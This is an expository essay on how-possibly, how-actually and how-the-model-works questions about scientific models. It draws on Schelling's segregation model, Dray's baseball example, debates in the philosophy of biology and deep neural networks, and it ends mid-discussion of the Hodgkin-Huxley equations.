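# How-possibly, how-actually and how-the-model-works questions about scientific models

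## Three questions to ask of a scientific model

A scientific model is something people study to learn about something else, called its target. It can be an object, a set of equations or a computer program. Philosophers of science have long asked how work on a model can yield knowledge of its target. The question has become more pressing as scientists turn to deep neural networks, programs whose inner workings even their builders cannot fully follow. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) separates three questions one can ask when studying a model: how the model itself works, how some phenomenon could possibly come about, and how or why it actually comes about. The threefold list is Sullivan's, but the how-possibly and how-actually questions are older, and the debate about them began with the philosopher of history William Dray in the 1950s.

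Engineers who want to know how much resistance a ship will meet at sea can tow a 1:100 copy through water and measure the drag. The copy is the model and the ship is the target. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, Roman Frigg and Stephan Hartmann use this case to show that the engineers cannot simply multiply the copy's resistance by a hundred to get the ship's, because the two are related in a complicated, nonlinear way. After measuring the drag, the engineers know something about the model, but they need further work to learn about the ship.

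Most models also contain idealisations, which are deliberate falsehoods that make a problem tractable or isolate one factor in it. A physicist calculating how a puck slides across a rink may treat the ice as frictionless, knowing that it has a little friction.

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) divided any explanation into the explanandum, which describes what is to be explained, and the explanans, the statements that explain it. In their example, a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, and the mercury drops for a moment before it rises. The explanandum describes that drop. The explanans includes the general laws of how glass and mercury expand, and the fact that the heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and leaves more room for the mercury.

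### Schelling's segregation model

Sullivan introduces the three questions with a model from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). Schelling wanted to know how much separation between black and white households could result from individual choices about neighbours. He placed two kinds of counter at random on a board of 13 by 16 squares, left about 30% of the squares empty, and moved the counters by hand. The neighbours of a counter, or "agent", are the agents on the eight squares around it. An agent stays where it is if enough of its neighbours are of its own type. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square where enough of its neighbours would be. The moves continue until every agent can stay.

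In the version Sullivan uses, "enough" means at least 30%, while Schelling worked mostly with one half. Under the 30% rule, an agent with all eight neighbouring squares occupied moves if two of its neighbours are of its own type (25%) and stays if three are (37.5%). Any threshold above 25% and up to 37.5% has the same effect on such an agent, because neighbours come in whole numbers.

A single row is easier to follow on paper than a board. Take fourteen squares with six agents of type A, six of type B and two empty squares, shown as dots:

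`A B A · B B A B A A · B A B`

An agent's neighbours are the agents within two squares of it on either side. One neighbour of its own type is enough for an agent with up to three neighbours (at least 33%) but too few for an agent with four (25%). The agents are checked one at a time from left to right along the row, and this pass is repeated until no agent moves.

| Move | Agent | Own type among neighbours | Goes to square | Own type there | Row afterwards |
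|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B on square 2 | 0 of 2 | 4 | 2 of 3 | `A · A B B B A B A A · B A B` |
| 2 | A on square 7 | 1 of 4 | 11 | 3 of 4 | `A · A B B B · B A A A B A B` |
| 3 | B on square 12 | 1 of 4 | 7 | 3 of 4 | `A · A B B B B B A A A · A B` |
| 4 | B on square 14 | 0 of 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 | `A B A B B B B B A A A · A ·` |
| 5 | A on square 3 | 1 of 4 | 12 | 3 of 3 | `A B · B B B B B A A A A A ·` |
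| 6 | A on square 1 | 0 of 1 | 14 | 2 of 2 | `· B · B B B B B A A A A A A` |

After six moves every agent can stay, and the two types have separated completely. Summed over all agents, 12 of 34 neighbours (35%) were of the agent's own type at the start and 34 of 40 (85%) at the end, although the threshold was only 30%.

The order of events matters more than the totals. The agents on squares 2, 7, 8 and 13 started below the threshold, but only two of them moved, because moves by nearby agents raised the other two above it. The remaining four moves came from agents that met the threshold in the original row. The B on square 12, for instance, met it with one B among three neighbours until an A arrived on square 11 and made it one among four. When the B on square 12 left, the B on square 14 had no B nearby. Starting each pass from the right-hand end gives six different moves and a slightly different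 final row, again with all the Bs on one side and all the As on the other. Schelling also noticed on his boards that the order of moves changes the particular outcome a good deal but its general character rather little.

A row of fourteen squares exaggerates the effect, since an agent with four neighbours needs two of its own type to meet the 30% rule, which is half. On larger boards, when agents demanded that half their neighbours be of their own type, Schelling found at least four like neighbours for every unlike one, which he thought striking. When they demanded about one third, the ratio stayed below 1.5 to one, and he called the segregation slight. In NetLogo's *Segregation*, a version that comes with a popular simulation package, agents with a 30% threshold start with about 50% like neighbours and end with about 70% on average. That is noticeably more than Schelling got from his one-third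 demand, probably in part because he required only two like neighbours even when an agent had eight, whereas a 30% threshold requires three. Hayes (2013), a science writer, ran the NetLogo version over a range of thresholds and found that at 25% or less, just below the 30% rule, the final board looks much like the random one.

### Three questions about one board

How does the simulation work? A correct answer states the rules: the shape of the board, who counts as a neighbour, the threshold, the order of moves, where a moving agent goes, and when the run stops. Even for a model this simple, it is easy to leave one out. Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, points out that Schelling never specified what happens when two suitable squares are equally near, or when no suitable square exists. Neither case arises in the row above, but anyone who programs the model has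 to decide how to handle both.

A fuller answer also explains why the rules have the results they do. Schelling explained why segregation climbs so steeply as the share of like neighbors that agents demand rises from about 35% to 50%. He described three effects that compound. A higher demand leaves more agents dissatisfied at the outset. Each agent that moves then settles among more of its own type and adds to their number. Each move also makes more of the previously satisfied agents dissatisfied.

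Mathematicians and computer scientists have since proved less obvious results about the model. Hayes describes work on a version in which the agents form a ring with no empty places, and two badly placed agents of opposite types swap. For thresholds below about 0.353, hardly anything changes. Between that value and one half, the ring ends up in longer single-type blocks than at exactly one half, so a more tolerant rule produces more segregation. Robert Kleinberg, one of the computer scientists involved, attributes this to small blocks that form early and never break up. At one half, many of these blocks form and stop one another from growing. Below one half, fewer form, so each has more room to grow.

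All of this concerns only the model. One can show that an answer of this kind is wrong by reading the code, rerunning the program or finding a mistake in a proof. For example, the table above refutes the claim that only the agents below the threshold at the start do the sorting. Census data could not refute or support that claim.

Schelling himself wanted to know whether segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, without organised discrimination, which is a how-possibly question. The rules are no longer enough to answer it, because they cover only counters and squares. Sullivan argues that an interpretation has to be added, in which the two types of counter stand for people of different races, the empty squares for vacant houses, and the threshold for a preference about who lives next door. Under that interpretation, the run describes a possible cause of segregation. The answer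 also has to show that preferences can produce segregation alone, and the model's idealisations help to show this. The model contains no landlords, banks, laws, prices or differences of income, so none of them can be producing the clusters.

An answer to the how-possibly question fails if the clusters do not follow from the assumptions, or follow only from some incidental feature of the program. Hayes has a worry of this sort. Sending a badly placed agent to the nearest suitable square, as Schelling did, seems in some cases to give dramatically different results from sending it to a random one, and small changes in which moves the rules allow also have large effects. If so, a run with one set of rules shows what can happen under those rules, and a claim about mild preferences in general needs runs under many others. The answer would also fail if the preference turned out not to be mild, or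 if no human population could be as the assumptions describe. Philosophers disagree about how strong this "could" has to be. But the how-possibly answer would still hold if we discovered that housing law caused the segregation in some particular city.

The remaining question is why real cities are segregated. Sullivan separates the question of why so many populations are segregated from the question of why a particular one is. To answer either, we have to interpret the model's parts as corresponding to features of real populations, and we need evidence that racial preferences drive where people move. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence link uncertainty. The answer is wrong if people lack the preferences, if they have them but move for other reasons, or if something else produced the pattern.

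Schelling himself named the main rival explanations. One is organised action, legal or illegal. Another is the economic process that separates rich from poor and, because income is correlated with colour, white from black. He added that the causes mix. Differences in income might produce some initial separation, which might make people conscious of colour, and discrimination might then complete the separation. In that case, removing the differences in income would not undo it.

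A resemblance between the final board and a city map cannot settle the matter either. Schelling warned that one usually cannot infer individual motives from the aggregate pattern, and a lesser-known model supports his warning. James Sakoda, a social psychologist who had devised an early checkerboard model in his 1949 dissertation, let agents move according to positive, neutral or negative attitudes towards each group. Hegselmann shows that two different sets of attitudes in Sakoda's model lead to about the same final clusters. One set is dislike for the other group and indifference to one's own. A researcher who saw only the clusters could not tell which set had produced them.

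A person can consistently admire Schelling's model as an answer to the how-possibly question and reject it as an answer to the how-actually question. The statistician Cosma Shalizi does both in *The Schelling Model* (2012), an entry in his online notebooks. He calls the model extremely beautiful and credits it with profound lessons about how individual actions can add up to outcomes nobody wants, but adds that it has "absolutely nothing to do with" the origins of racial segregation as Americans actually practised it. The second judgement is a historical claim and needs historical evidence, which the model could not have supplied either way.

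### Questions that ask for no explanation

Many questions people ask of models fall outside all three kinds. Sullivan's main example from machine learning is Deep Patient, a neural network that Riccardo Miotto and colleagues built at Mount Sinai in New York and described in 2016. They trained it on the medical records of about 700,000 patients and tested its predictions on 76,214 of them, covering 78 medical problems from severe diabetes to schizophrenia. "Which disease is this patient likely to develop?" is a question of classification or prediction. The right answer is the name of a disease and includes no reason. Researchers can check it by waiting to see what the patient develops, or by looking at records that the network did not have.

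Such answers can be accurate, well supported and useful without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a field guide to birds, which may describe a species perfectly but not explain why it looks or behaves as it does. Prediction is closer to explanation than description is. Hempel and Oppenheim held that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had it in time could have used it to predict the event. It does not follow that every successful prediction is an explanation. An estate agent might correctly forecast next year's mix of residents on a street from the last ten years' figures without knowing why anyone moves.

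The wording of a question often doesn't show what kind of question it is. People in a clinic may well use "Why does the network predict diabetes for this patient?" and "Why will this patient get diabetes?" interchangeably. The first is about a program, and a complete answer would trace how the patient's record led to the output, whereas the second is about the patient's body. An answer to one can be correct while the corresponding answer to the other is missing or false, for instance if the network relies on a feature of the records that is correlated with diabetes but plays no part in causing it.

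### What a deep neural network is

A deep neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data as numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture or the entries in a medical record. The output layer gives the result, such as a score for each of several diseases. The layers between them are called hidden layers, and a network with many of these is "deep". In the basic design, every unit receives the values of all the units in the layer before it. It multiplies each value by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose a unit using this function receives the values 0.8 and 0.5 over connections with weights 2 and −1. The sum is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, so the unit passes on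 1.1. If the second weight were −4, the sum would be −0.4 and the unit would pass on zero. A single unit does nothing more than this, but a network with hundreds of layers can have hundreds of millions of weights, and the large language models behind chatbots have many more.

The modeller chooses the number of layers and units, the function each unit applies and the data, but training sets the weights, which usually start out random. In the simplest case, the modeller has examples with known answers, such as pictures with correct labels. The program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. Over many repetitions, the errors shrink. In a network trained to recognise pictures, units in the early layers typically come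 to respond to lines and edges, and units in later layers to larger and more abstract arrangements.

A network can fit accidental quirks of its training examples and do badly on anything else, so low training error is not enough. Modellers therefore hold back some examples as test data, which play no part in setting the network's weights, and measure how well it does on them. A network that does well on new cases generalises. Inferring future performance from test results assumes that future cases will resemble those in the data, which is why modellers want training and test examples to have similar distributions. A good test score thus shows that the network answers classification questions well for cases like those in the data.

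Schelling wrote down every rule that the counters on his checkerboard followed. Someone who trains a network knows the training procedure and can print out every weight, but cannot say what most of the weights contribute to a given answer. The how-the-model-works question is therefore hard for networks in a way it wasn't for Schelling's model, though Sullivan denies that this ignorance is the main obstacle to using networks to explain the world.

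## How-possibly explanation

The term "how-possibly explanation" comes from a dispute about how historians explain events. In 1942 Carl Hempel argued that they do it as physicists do, by deducing the event from general laws and the particular circumstances. Philosophers call this the covering-law model. A historian may write, for example, that Louis XIV died unpopular because he pursued policies that harmed France. Hempel considered this only a sketch of an explanation. A complete version would add a law, perhaps that rulers who harm their subjects' interests become unpopular. It would then show that the event had to happen or, if the law was only statistical, that it was likely.

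William Dray thought this a poor description of what historians do. *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?*, a post on a University of Turku blog, recounts his objections that historians rarely cite laws and that the laws philosophers supply for them tend to end up empty. To make the law about rulers hold, its defender has to add conditions such as foreign wars, the persecution of religious minorities and a parasitic court, until the law covers few rulers besides Louis. Dray made a separate argument about how-possibly explanation in *Explaining Why and Explaining How* (1957), the last chapter of his book *Laws and Explanation in History*. It concerns explanations that do not answer a "why" question at all.

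### The fielder and the ladder

Dray took his example from a magazine. A radio announcer at a baseball game in Victoria, British Columbia, told listeners that a long fly ball was going to hit high up on the fence, and then that the centre fielder had caught it. Listeners who knew that the fence was twenty feet high could not understand how he had reached the ball. The spectators could have told them that the fielder had run up a ladder to the scorekeeper's high platform at the back of centre field and caught the ball from there.

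Mentioning the platform explains the catch because it removes a conflict between two of the listeners' beliefs. They were inclined to believe the announcer, but they also believed that nobody can reach a ball twenty feet up. The explanation does not give the fielder's reasons for trying so hard, such as a threatened pay cut. It also does not rely on a generalisation about how often fielders catch long fly balls, which the listeners already knew and which had not resolved their puzzle. Dray called this explaining how-possibly, which means rebutting a presumption that the event could not have happened. He contrasted it with explaining why-necessarily, which means rebutting a presumption that the event need not have happened, by showing that it had to.

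Dray thought that the platform explains the catch, though he agreed that it also corrects the listeners' wrong picture of the field. A listener who has heard about the platform might try the puzzle on a friend and later give "the explanation", and nobody would think the word misplaced. The platform explains the catch because it removes the reason for thinking the catch impossible, which not just any correction would do.

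Historians give explanations of this kind too. Dray cites M. Ashley, who explained the dissolution of the Short Parliament in 1640 by the late arrival of Laud and Strafford at the Privy Council meeting that decided on it. Strafford was influential and opposed the dissolution, so a reader would expect him to have prevented it. His late arrival removes that expectation, though it does not show why the council decided as it did. Explanations of this kind also apply to events that do not depend on human choice. A skier who hears that an avalanche has destroyed a resort where there is never much snow will say this is impossible, until someone mentions that the winter was unusually severe.

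Mentioning the platform fully answers the listeners' question, which was how the fielder could have caught the ball given the height of the fence. A defender of the covering-law model can object that the platform was only a necessary condition of the catch. The fielder also had to climb the ladder in time and hold on to the ball, so the explanation looks unfinished until someone adds sufficient conditions and a law. But demanding sufficient conditions changes the question, and Dray accused his critics of "answering unasked questions". He conceded that someone who has learned how something was possible can always ask why it happened, whereas someone who has learned why it had to happen cannot sensibly ask how it could have.

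Dray defended the thesis again in 1968 with only minor concessions. He also made clear that the cited condition must be real. A listener who guesses that there may have been a ladder has, in his terms, only a "possible explanation how-possibly". Most later philosophers use "how-possibly explanation" more loosely, for any account of how something could come about that does not assert that it came about that way.

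### Hempel's reply

Hempel (1965), in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, replied that Dray had described a fact about audiences. Whether an argument makes something clear to a person depends on what that person already believes. This is also true of proofs, since one that satisfies a beginner may not satisfy a mathematician. But logicians have a concept of proof that does not refer to anyone's state of mind, and Hempel wanted the same for explanation. He classed how-possibly questions as pragmatic, meaning that they depend on the person asking, because people ask them only when their beliefs seem to rule out what happened or make it very unlikely. The spectators in Victoria had no such question because they could see the platform.

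In Hempel's own example, a friend reports that his teaspoon melted in a cup of hot punch at a New Year's party. This seems impossible if one assumes that no metal melts at so low a temperature, but Wood's alloy does, and practical jokers have spoons made of it. Anyone who then establishes that this spoon was made of Wood's alloy can give a full covering-law explanation. In general, Hempel thought, one should find the assumptions behind the question and show either that one of them is false or that they do not rule out the event. If the assumptions only make the event improbable, one can also add facts that make it less improbable. In a footnote, he largely endorsed John Passmore's remark that, unless one is merely guessing, to answer a how-possibly question is to sketch a why-necessarily explanation.

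Hempel was surely right that the question depends on who is asking, but another case in the same footnote supports Dray. Suppose someone believes that spilling salt always brings bad luck within three days, spills some, and has no bad luck. They might ask, "How could I possibly have escaped?" The only answer is that the belief is false. Hempel admitted that no why-necessarily explanation of the escape is available, so at least in this case, one can answer a how-possibly question satisfactorily without sketching anything further.

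The later paper *Possibilist Explanation* introduces "possibilist laws", which state that an event is not possible without some condition. On this view, the platform explains the catch because it is a law that nobody can reach a ball at that height without something to stand on. The law is general, as Hempel wanted, but in keeping with Dray's point, one cannot deduce from it that the fielder would make the catch.

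### Unfinished explanations

Philosophers of biology took over Dray's term, and many changed its meaning. In *Understanding With Models*, Philippe Verreault-Julien traces the change to Hempel's notion of a "potential explanation", an argument that has the form of a covering-law explanation but whose premises need not be true. He observes that several later writers used Dray's term for this notion. Dray thought how-possibly explanations differed in form from other explanations, whereas these writers think they have the same form but lack the evidence.

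Robert Brandon's 1990 account of adaptation is the best-known example. Biologists often propose that a trait evolved because it was good for something, and critics complain that such proposals are easy to invent. Brandon asked what it would take to establish one completely. Pearson (2018), in *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology*, lists his five requirements. Suppose a biologist proposes that dark wings spread through a population of moths because they hid the moths from birds on sooty bark. The biologist would need:

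1. evidence that selection took place, for instance that dark moths survived better than pale ones;
2. an ecological explanation of the selection, here that birds overlook dark moths on dark trunks;
3. an account of the genetics, or at least evidence that moths inherit their wing colour;
4. information about the population's structure, such as how much it interbreeds with others and whether selection differs from place to place;
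5. evidence from the family tree about which colour came first, since if the ancestors were dark, it is the pale wings that need explaining.

A proposal that meets only some of these requirements is a how-possibly explanation in Brandon's sense, and it becomes a how-actually explanation when the rest of the evidence is found. David Resnik (1991) agreed that the difference is one of degree, and defended how-possibly explanations as guides to research because they help researchers decide what to look for next. Pearson notes, however, that most of Resnik's examples lack some of the explanatory factors themselves. A biologist who knows that birds eat pale moths but not how moths inherit their colour has an incomplete explanation, which is a different problem from having a complete explanation but no data to support it.

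Alexander Rosenberg, another philosopher of biology, argues that how-possibly explanations are incomplete because one can always then ask for a why-necessarily explanation, while the reverse makes no sense. Dray conceded the same asymmetry in 1957. But there is more to find out after almost any answer, so the asymmetry cannot show that the how-possibly question is unanswered.

### Kinds of how-possibly explanation

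Patrick Forber (2010) sided with Dray. In his view, Brandon's how-possibly explanations are how-actually explanations that biologists have not yet confirmed, and genuine how-possibly explanations have a different aim. Forber distinguishes three kinds of explanation by the questions they answer about evolution. A global how-possibly explanation answers whether some process could produce a given kind of change in an idealised population. A local how-possibly explanation answers whether a known process could have produced the outcome observed in a real population, given what biologists know about that population. A how-actually explanation answers why exactly that outcome occurred.

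Suppose, in the moth example, that dark and pale moths breed true and that dark ones leave 10% more offspring. The ratio of dark to pale then grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. If there is one dark moth for every 99 pale ones at the start, dark moths are in the majority after 49 generations, because 1.1 multiplied by itself 49 times is about 107. This is a global explanation. It involves no soot, birds or particular wood, and nothing in it needs confirming except the arithmetic. A local explanation would start from an actual wood where dark moths were rare in one year and common fifty generations later. It would show that hunting by birds could have caused the change, consistent with everything else biologists know about the place.

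Forber considers global explanations complete because they only have to show that an outcome is consistent with a specified set of information. The philosopher Thomas Reydon replied that global explanations still lack something to explain, and that local ones have the same structure as Brandon's. Pearson objects that Forber lets only formal models give complete how-possibly explanations. He adds a case in which scientists want to know whether a whole approach suits a phenomenon. An investor can choose the right strategy and still pick the wrong shares. Similarly, Pearson argues, the nineteenth-century biologist Wilhelm His could use simple physical models to show that a way of explaining animal development was appropriate, even though the models did not give all the factors at work in any animal.

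Johannes Persson (2011), in *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly*, thinks that philosophers have been too eager to reduce how-possibly explanation to something else. He finds three varieties, each with a place in science. The first shows that people's prior beliefs do not rule an event out, usually once some of those beliefs are revised. The second offers a potential explanation, often one of several, and leaves open whether it is true. The third, which has attracted less interest, shows that a mechanism could produce the event and did, without giving all the details. Dray's baseball story fits the third variety as well as the first, because the platform was really there and the fielder used it. Philosophers with quite different ideas of how-possibly explanation can therefore all use the story as an example.

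### "Possibly (p because q)"

Verreault-Julien's own proposal, which he also published as *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?* (2018), is to classify explanations by what a person who gives one asserts. Let *p* describe the phenomenon and *q* whatever explains it. A how-actually explanation has the form

*p because q*

and a how-possibly explanation has the form

*◇(p because q)*

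where the diamond means "it is possible that". "Because" stands for whatever relation one thinks does the explaining, such as causation or falling under a law, and *q* can combine a general claim with particular circumstances.

The position of the possibility operator (◇) matters. Dray's baseball explanation has the form *◇p because c*, where *c* is a circumstance. The catch was possible because there was a platform. The operator applies only to the event, and the speaker asserts the "because" outright. Schelling's checkerboard does not fit this form, as Verreault-Julien points out. Nobody doubted that segregation was possible, but people did doubt that anything milder than strong discriminatory preferences could produce it. Mild preferences are not a necessary condition of segregation either, since laws or differences in income could also cause it.

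Attaching a diamond to *p* and another to *q* would not work either, because a barometer can fall and a storm can break, but storms do not break because barometers fall. Sometimes only the connection is in doubt. In *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain* (2023), Verreault-Julien argues that a very simple model may accurately represent both the phenomenon and the proposed cause, yet only possibly explain the phenomenon by that cause. A diamond in front of the whole claim covers doubt about the event, the cause or the link between them.

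A claim of this form is true or false. If *p because q* is true, then so is *◇(p because q)*, but the reverse does not hold. For example, it may be true that mild preferences could have segregated a city even though they did not. The possibility claim is false if the proposed cause could not exist or could not have the effect. Verreault-Julien gives the example of young-earth creationists, who hold that a flood carved the Grand Canyon. Since such a flood could not have done so, their account fails even as a how-possibly explanation. Hempel's potential explanations cannot fail in this way, because they only need the right form. That standard would admit even Rudyard Kipling's children's story in which a camel gets its hump by saying "Humph!" too often.

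Someone can therefore have excellent evidence for a how-possibly explanation and none for the corresponding how-actually explanation. For example, evidence that bird predation *can* change the colour of a moth population fully supports the how-possibly claim, but may barely support the claim that it did so in a particular wood. This is a good reason to reject Brandon's single scale. But Verreault-Julien also disagrees with Dray and Forber, who think that different questions call for different kinds of explanation. A how-actually explanation often answers a how-possibly question, because whatever happened was possible.

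With the formula in hand, Verreault-Julien compares the earlier accounts:

| Account | What has to be possible, and in what sense | What has to be actual |
|---|---|---|
| Dray | The event, probably in the sense that what we know does not rule it out | The necessary condition |
| Hempel (potential explanations) | The explanation, logically | Nothing |
| Brandon | The circumstances and the link, given what biologists know | The general evolutionary process |
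| Forber, local | The circumstances and the link, causally | The outcome and the general process |
| Forber, global | Everything, causally | Nothing |

He concludes that recent accounts such as Brandon's and Forber's differ little in form. They disagree mostly about which kind of possibility matters and how much of the explanation has to be actual.

The philosopher Raphael van Riel asks how idealised models can show that something is possible when many of them describe things that could not exist. Physicists model water both as a collection of particles and as a continuous medium, for example, and it cannot be both. Verreault-Julien answers that the possibility claim is about the world, and the model is only evidence for it. A physicist's calculation can support a claim about real pucks even if the frictionless ice in it is impossible. This removes the contradiction but leaves open why such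 a model should count as evidence. Verreault-Julien assumes that some idealised models do, and allows that the more impossible a model's contents are, the less it may support.

### One claim under four readings

"Possible" has several meanings, and Verreault-Julien lets the diamond stand for any of them. Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, and mathematically possible if it is consistent with the relevant mathematics. The laws of nature rule out much more. A solid sphere of uranium a kilometre across is impossible because it would set off a chain reaction long before it reached that size, but a gold sphere of the same size is possible even if none exists. Causal possibility, which interests scientists most often, concerns what causes can produce. All of these are objective, meaning that they do not depend on what anyone knows, unlike epistemic possibility. Something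 is epistemically possible for a person or a community if what they know does not rule it out.

Something can be possible in one of these senses but not the other. For someone who has not done the division, it is epistemically possible that 1,001 is prime, but it is mathematically impossible, since 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13. Conversely, the fielder in Victoria could objectively have dropped the ball, but for anyone who knows that he caught it, it is not epistemically possible that he did.

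Someone might claim that a certain city is possibly segregated because its households moved whenever fewer than 30% of their neighbours shared their colour. If "possibly" means only that this is logically possible, the claim is true but hardly interesting. It would be just as true with a threshold of 5%, or with households moving according to the phases of the moon.

Read mathematically, the how-possibly claim is about what follows from rules like Schelling's, which one can find out by moving counters or proving theorems. The 30% rule, for example, sorted the fourteen-square row. With a threshold of 20%, the claim would fail for typical boards, which Hayes found end up looking much like random ones. A 20% board might happen to start out segregated, but the rule would not be the reason, and the diamond applies to the whole claim, including the "because".

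The causal reading requires that real households can notice who their neighbours are, care about it to roughly this degree, find vacant homes and afford to move, and that moves made for this reason can add up to separate districts. Running the model cannot show that these conditions hold. If they do, the causal claim stays true even after historians discover that discriminatory laws segregated the city.

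On the epistemic reading, the claim was true before the historians' discovery and is still true for people who have not heard of it, but it is false for everyone who has. Two people can therefore agree about Schelling and the city but disagree over whether he gave a how-possibly explanation of its segregation, if one means causal possibility and the other means epistemic possibility.

### Are possible explanations worth having?

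If an explanation only has to be possible, one can produce as many as one likes. *How-possibly explanations in economics: anything goes?*, by Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien, raises this worry in its subtitle. Economists build many models that do not claim to describe how any economy works, and if every such model counts as providing a possible explanation, providing one is not much of an achievement.

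The objection is strongest against claims of logical possibility. Showing that something is causally possible is much harder, and attempts can fail, as the creationists' do with the Grand Canyon. Even so, many true claims about causal possibility teach us nothing, such as the claim that a wealthy eccentric could have segregated a city by paying people to move.

Grüne-Yanoff answers that a possibility is worth learning about when people had thought it impossible. He argues that Schelling's model contradicted the belief that segregation requires strong discriminatory preferences. Anyone who held that belief would have inferred strong prejudice from a map showing segregation, and should no longer do so after seeing the checkerboard. The example of the eccentric with the chequebook contradicts no such belief. Grüne-Yanoff's answer keeps Dray's best idea, that a how-possibly explanation works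 against a presumption, but the presumption is now about the event's causes rather than the event itself. It also makes the value of a how-possibly explanation, though not its truth, depend on its audience.

Lindsay Brainard adds a different requirement. In *How to Explain How-Possibly* (2020), she distinguishes showing *that* something is possible from explaining *how* it is possible. Dray's listeners, for example, believed the announcer, so they already accepted that the catch had happened and was therefore possible, but they could not picture it. Brainard calls this state imaginative frustration. On her account, a how-possibly explanation must be a potential explanation of the event and must also relieve this frustration, so that the person who receives it can imagine how the event could come about.

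Hempel would have distrusted the second requirement. He warned that a vivid image can bring a feeling of understanding without explaining anything. His example was a theory of telepathy on which human minds are joined in a common subconscious, as islands that look separate are joined under the sea. The picture is easy to imagine, but it does not indicate when telepathy should occur. Brainard's first requirement excludes such cases, since Hempel denied that the theory was even a potential explanation. People who never felt any frustration are a harder problem for her. A child who assumes that fielders can jump twenty feet can picture the catch without help, so hearing about the platform would relieve no frustration. Yet it seems odd to conclude that the platform does not explain to the child how the catch was possible.

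### The objection from ignorance

The epistemic reading has its own problem, because if epistemically possible explanations are valuable, ignorance seems to be a way of getting more of them. Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling*, compares a haematologist and a layperson who are both trying to explain why some people developed blood clots after a COVID-19 vaccine. The layperson has more epistemically possible explanations, because the haematologist's knowledge rules out many that the layperson's does not.

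Each person starts with the same fixed list of candidate explanations and crosses off those that their knowledge rules out. Learning more can shorten the list but never lengthen it. For the catch in Victoria, the list might contain "he jumped", "the fence is lower than people think" and "he stood on something". A listener who knows the fence and the limits of the human body is left with only "he stood on something". A visitor who has never seen the ground keeps the last two explanations, and the child keeps all three.

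One weakness of the argument is that it assumes a fixed list of explanations. People who know little may be unable to formulate an explanation that their knowledge does not exclude. The haematologist could point to the vaccine's vector, its additives or its production process, but most laypeople could not have named a vector. Brainard's requirement partly addresses this, because an explanation counts as a how-possibly explanation for a person only if that person can imagine it. The argument still has force, however, because if the haematologist forgot about a decisive experiment, an explanation that she can already state would return to her list, even though she would have achieved nothing by forgetting.

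Verreault-Julien discusses the objection because of deep neural networks, whose users often don't know how an explanation was produced, but two of his replies apply more widely. One is to specify the kind of possibility at issue, since an explanation can be possible in one sense but not in another. The other is that an explanation may be worth pursuing even when it has little support. A doctor who lists possible diagnoses wants the list to include the right one and wants tests that will shorten it. Making the list longer does not in itself make it better. On this view, an epistemically possible explanation is valuable because of what investigators can do with it, and the layperson's long list has little value because the layperson cannot test anything on it.

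The objection does not apply to objective possibility, because forgetting an experiment does not change what a vaccine can do to the blood. But anyone who claims that something could objectively happen needs a positive reason, and it is not enough that nobody has ruled it out. The philosopher John Norton doubts much of this talk and thinks that speaking of possibilities is defensible only where the evidence allows them, as Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues (2025) report in *Modeling the Possible*. Their collection is the fullest recent treatment of the subject. Its editors complain that philosophers who discuss mechanisms have treated how-possibly models mainly as steps towards how-actually explanations and have overlooked their use in exploring things that never happen.

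Ylwa Sjölin Wirling has proposed that a model can supply the positive reason if it is similar to a real thing in the relevant respects, because what happens in the model is then evidence of what could happen to the real thing. She and Grüne-Yanoff also argue that idealisations may do less harm here than in models of what actually happens. That is plausible for Schelling's checkerboard, which is informative partly because of what it omits. Much then depends on which similarities are relevant. For the checkerboard, they probably include how people choose where to move, given Hayes's worry that the results depend on it.

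## How-actually explanation

Someone who gives a how-actually explanation claims that the causes or dependencies they cite exist and produce the phenomenon. In Verreault-Julien's notation, they assert *p because q* with no diamond in front. Existence alone is not enough. The platform in Victoria was real, but it would not explain the catch if the fielder had caught the ball from the roof of a parked van. Alisa Bokulich (2017), in *Models and Explanation*, calls explanation a success term, because an account that turns out to be wrong was never a genuine explanation, however satisfying people found it.

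### Truth, evidence and detail

An account can be true and still leave out most of the details, and each detail added is another way it could be false. "He stood on something" is true of the catch in Victoria, but the more detailed "He jumped from the third rung of a painter's stepladder" is false.

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver uses two scales to keep these matters apart. Both apply to models of mechanisms, which are parts and activities organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. The first scale runs from how-possibly through how-plausibly to how-actually models. How-possibly models are loosely constrained conjectures, how-plausibly models fit what scientists already know about the parts and their activities, and how-actually models describe the real parts and activities. The second scale runs from a sketch to an ideally complete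 description, and most scientific models lie between the two. A sketch has gaps, which its author often covers with filler terms such as "process" or "encode".

Daniel Weiskopf (2011) points out in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* that nobody can tell where a model belongs on the scale from how-possibly to how-actually by inspecting the model alone. He concludes that the scale measures degrees of evidential support. Linguists, for instance, derive sentences through formal sequences of operations, but psychologists have often found it hard to detect those operations in speakers. Evidential support differs from truth, though, because an untested conjecture may happen to describe the real mechanism. Its author would then have the right explanation but no good reason to believe it.

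Craver's main example is a model that reproduces a phenomenon accurately without establishing how it is actually produced. A nerve fibre carries signals as brief spikes of voltage called action potentials. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that reproduced the spike very accurately. In these equations, the ease with which potassium crosses the fibre's membrane is proportional to *n*⁴, where *n* is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the voltage and its recent history. One can picture four particles in the membrane that must all be in the right position before potassium can pass. If each is independently in position with probability *n*, all four are in position with probability *n*⁴, which is about 6% when *n* is 0.5 and 66% when *n* is 0.9.

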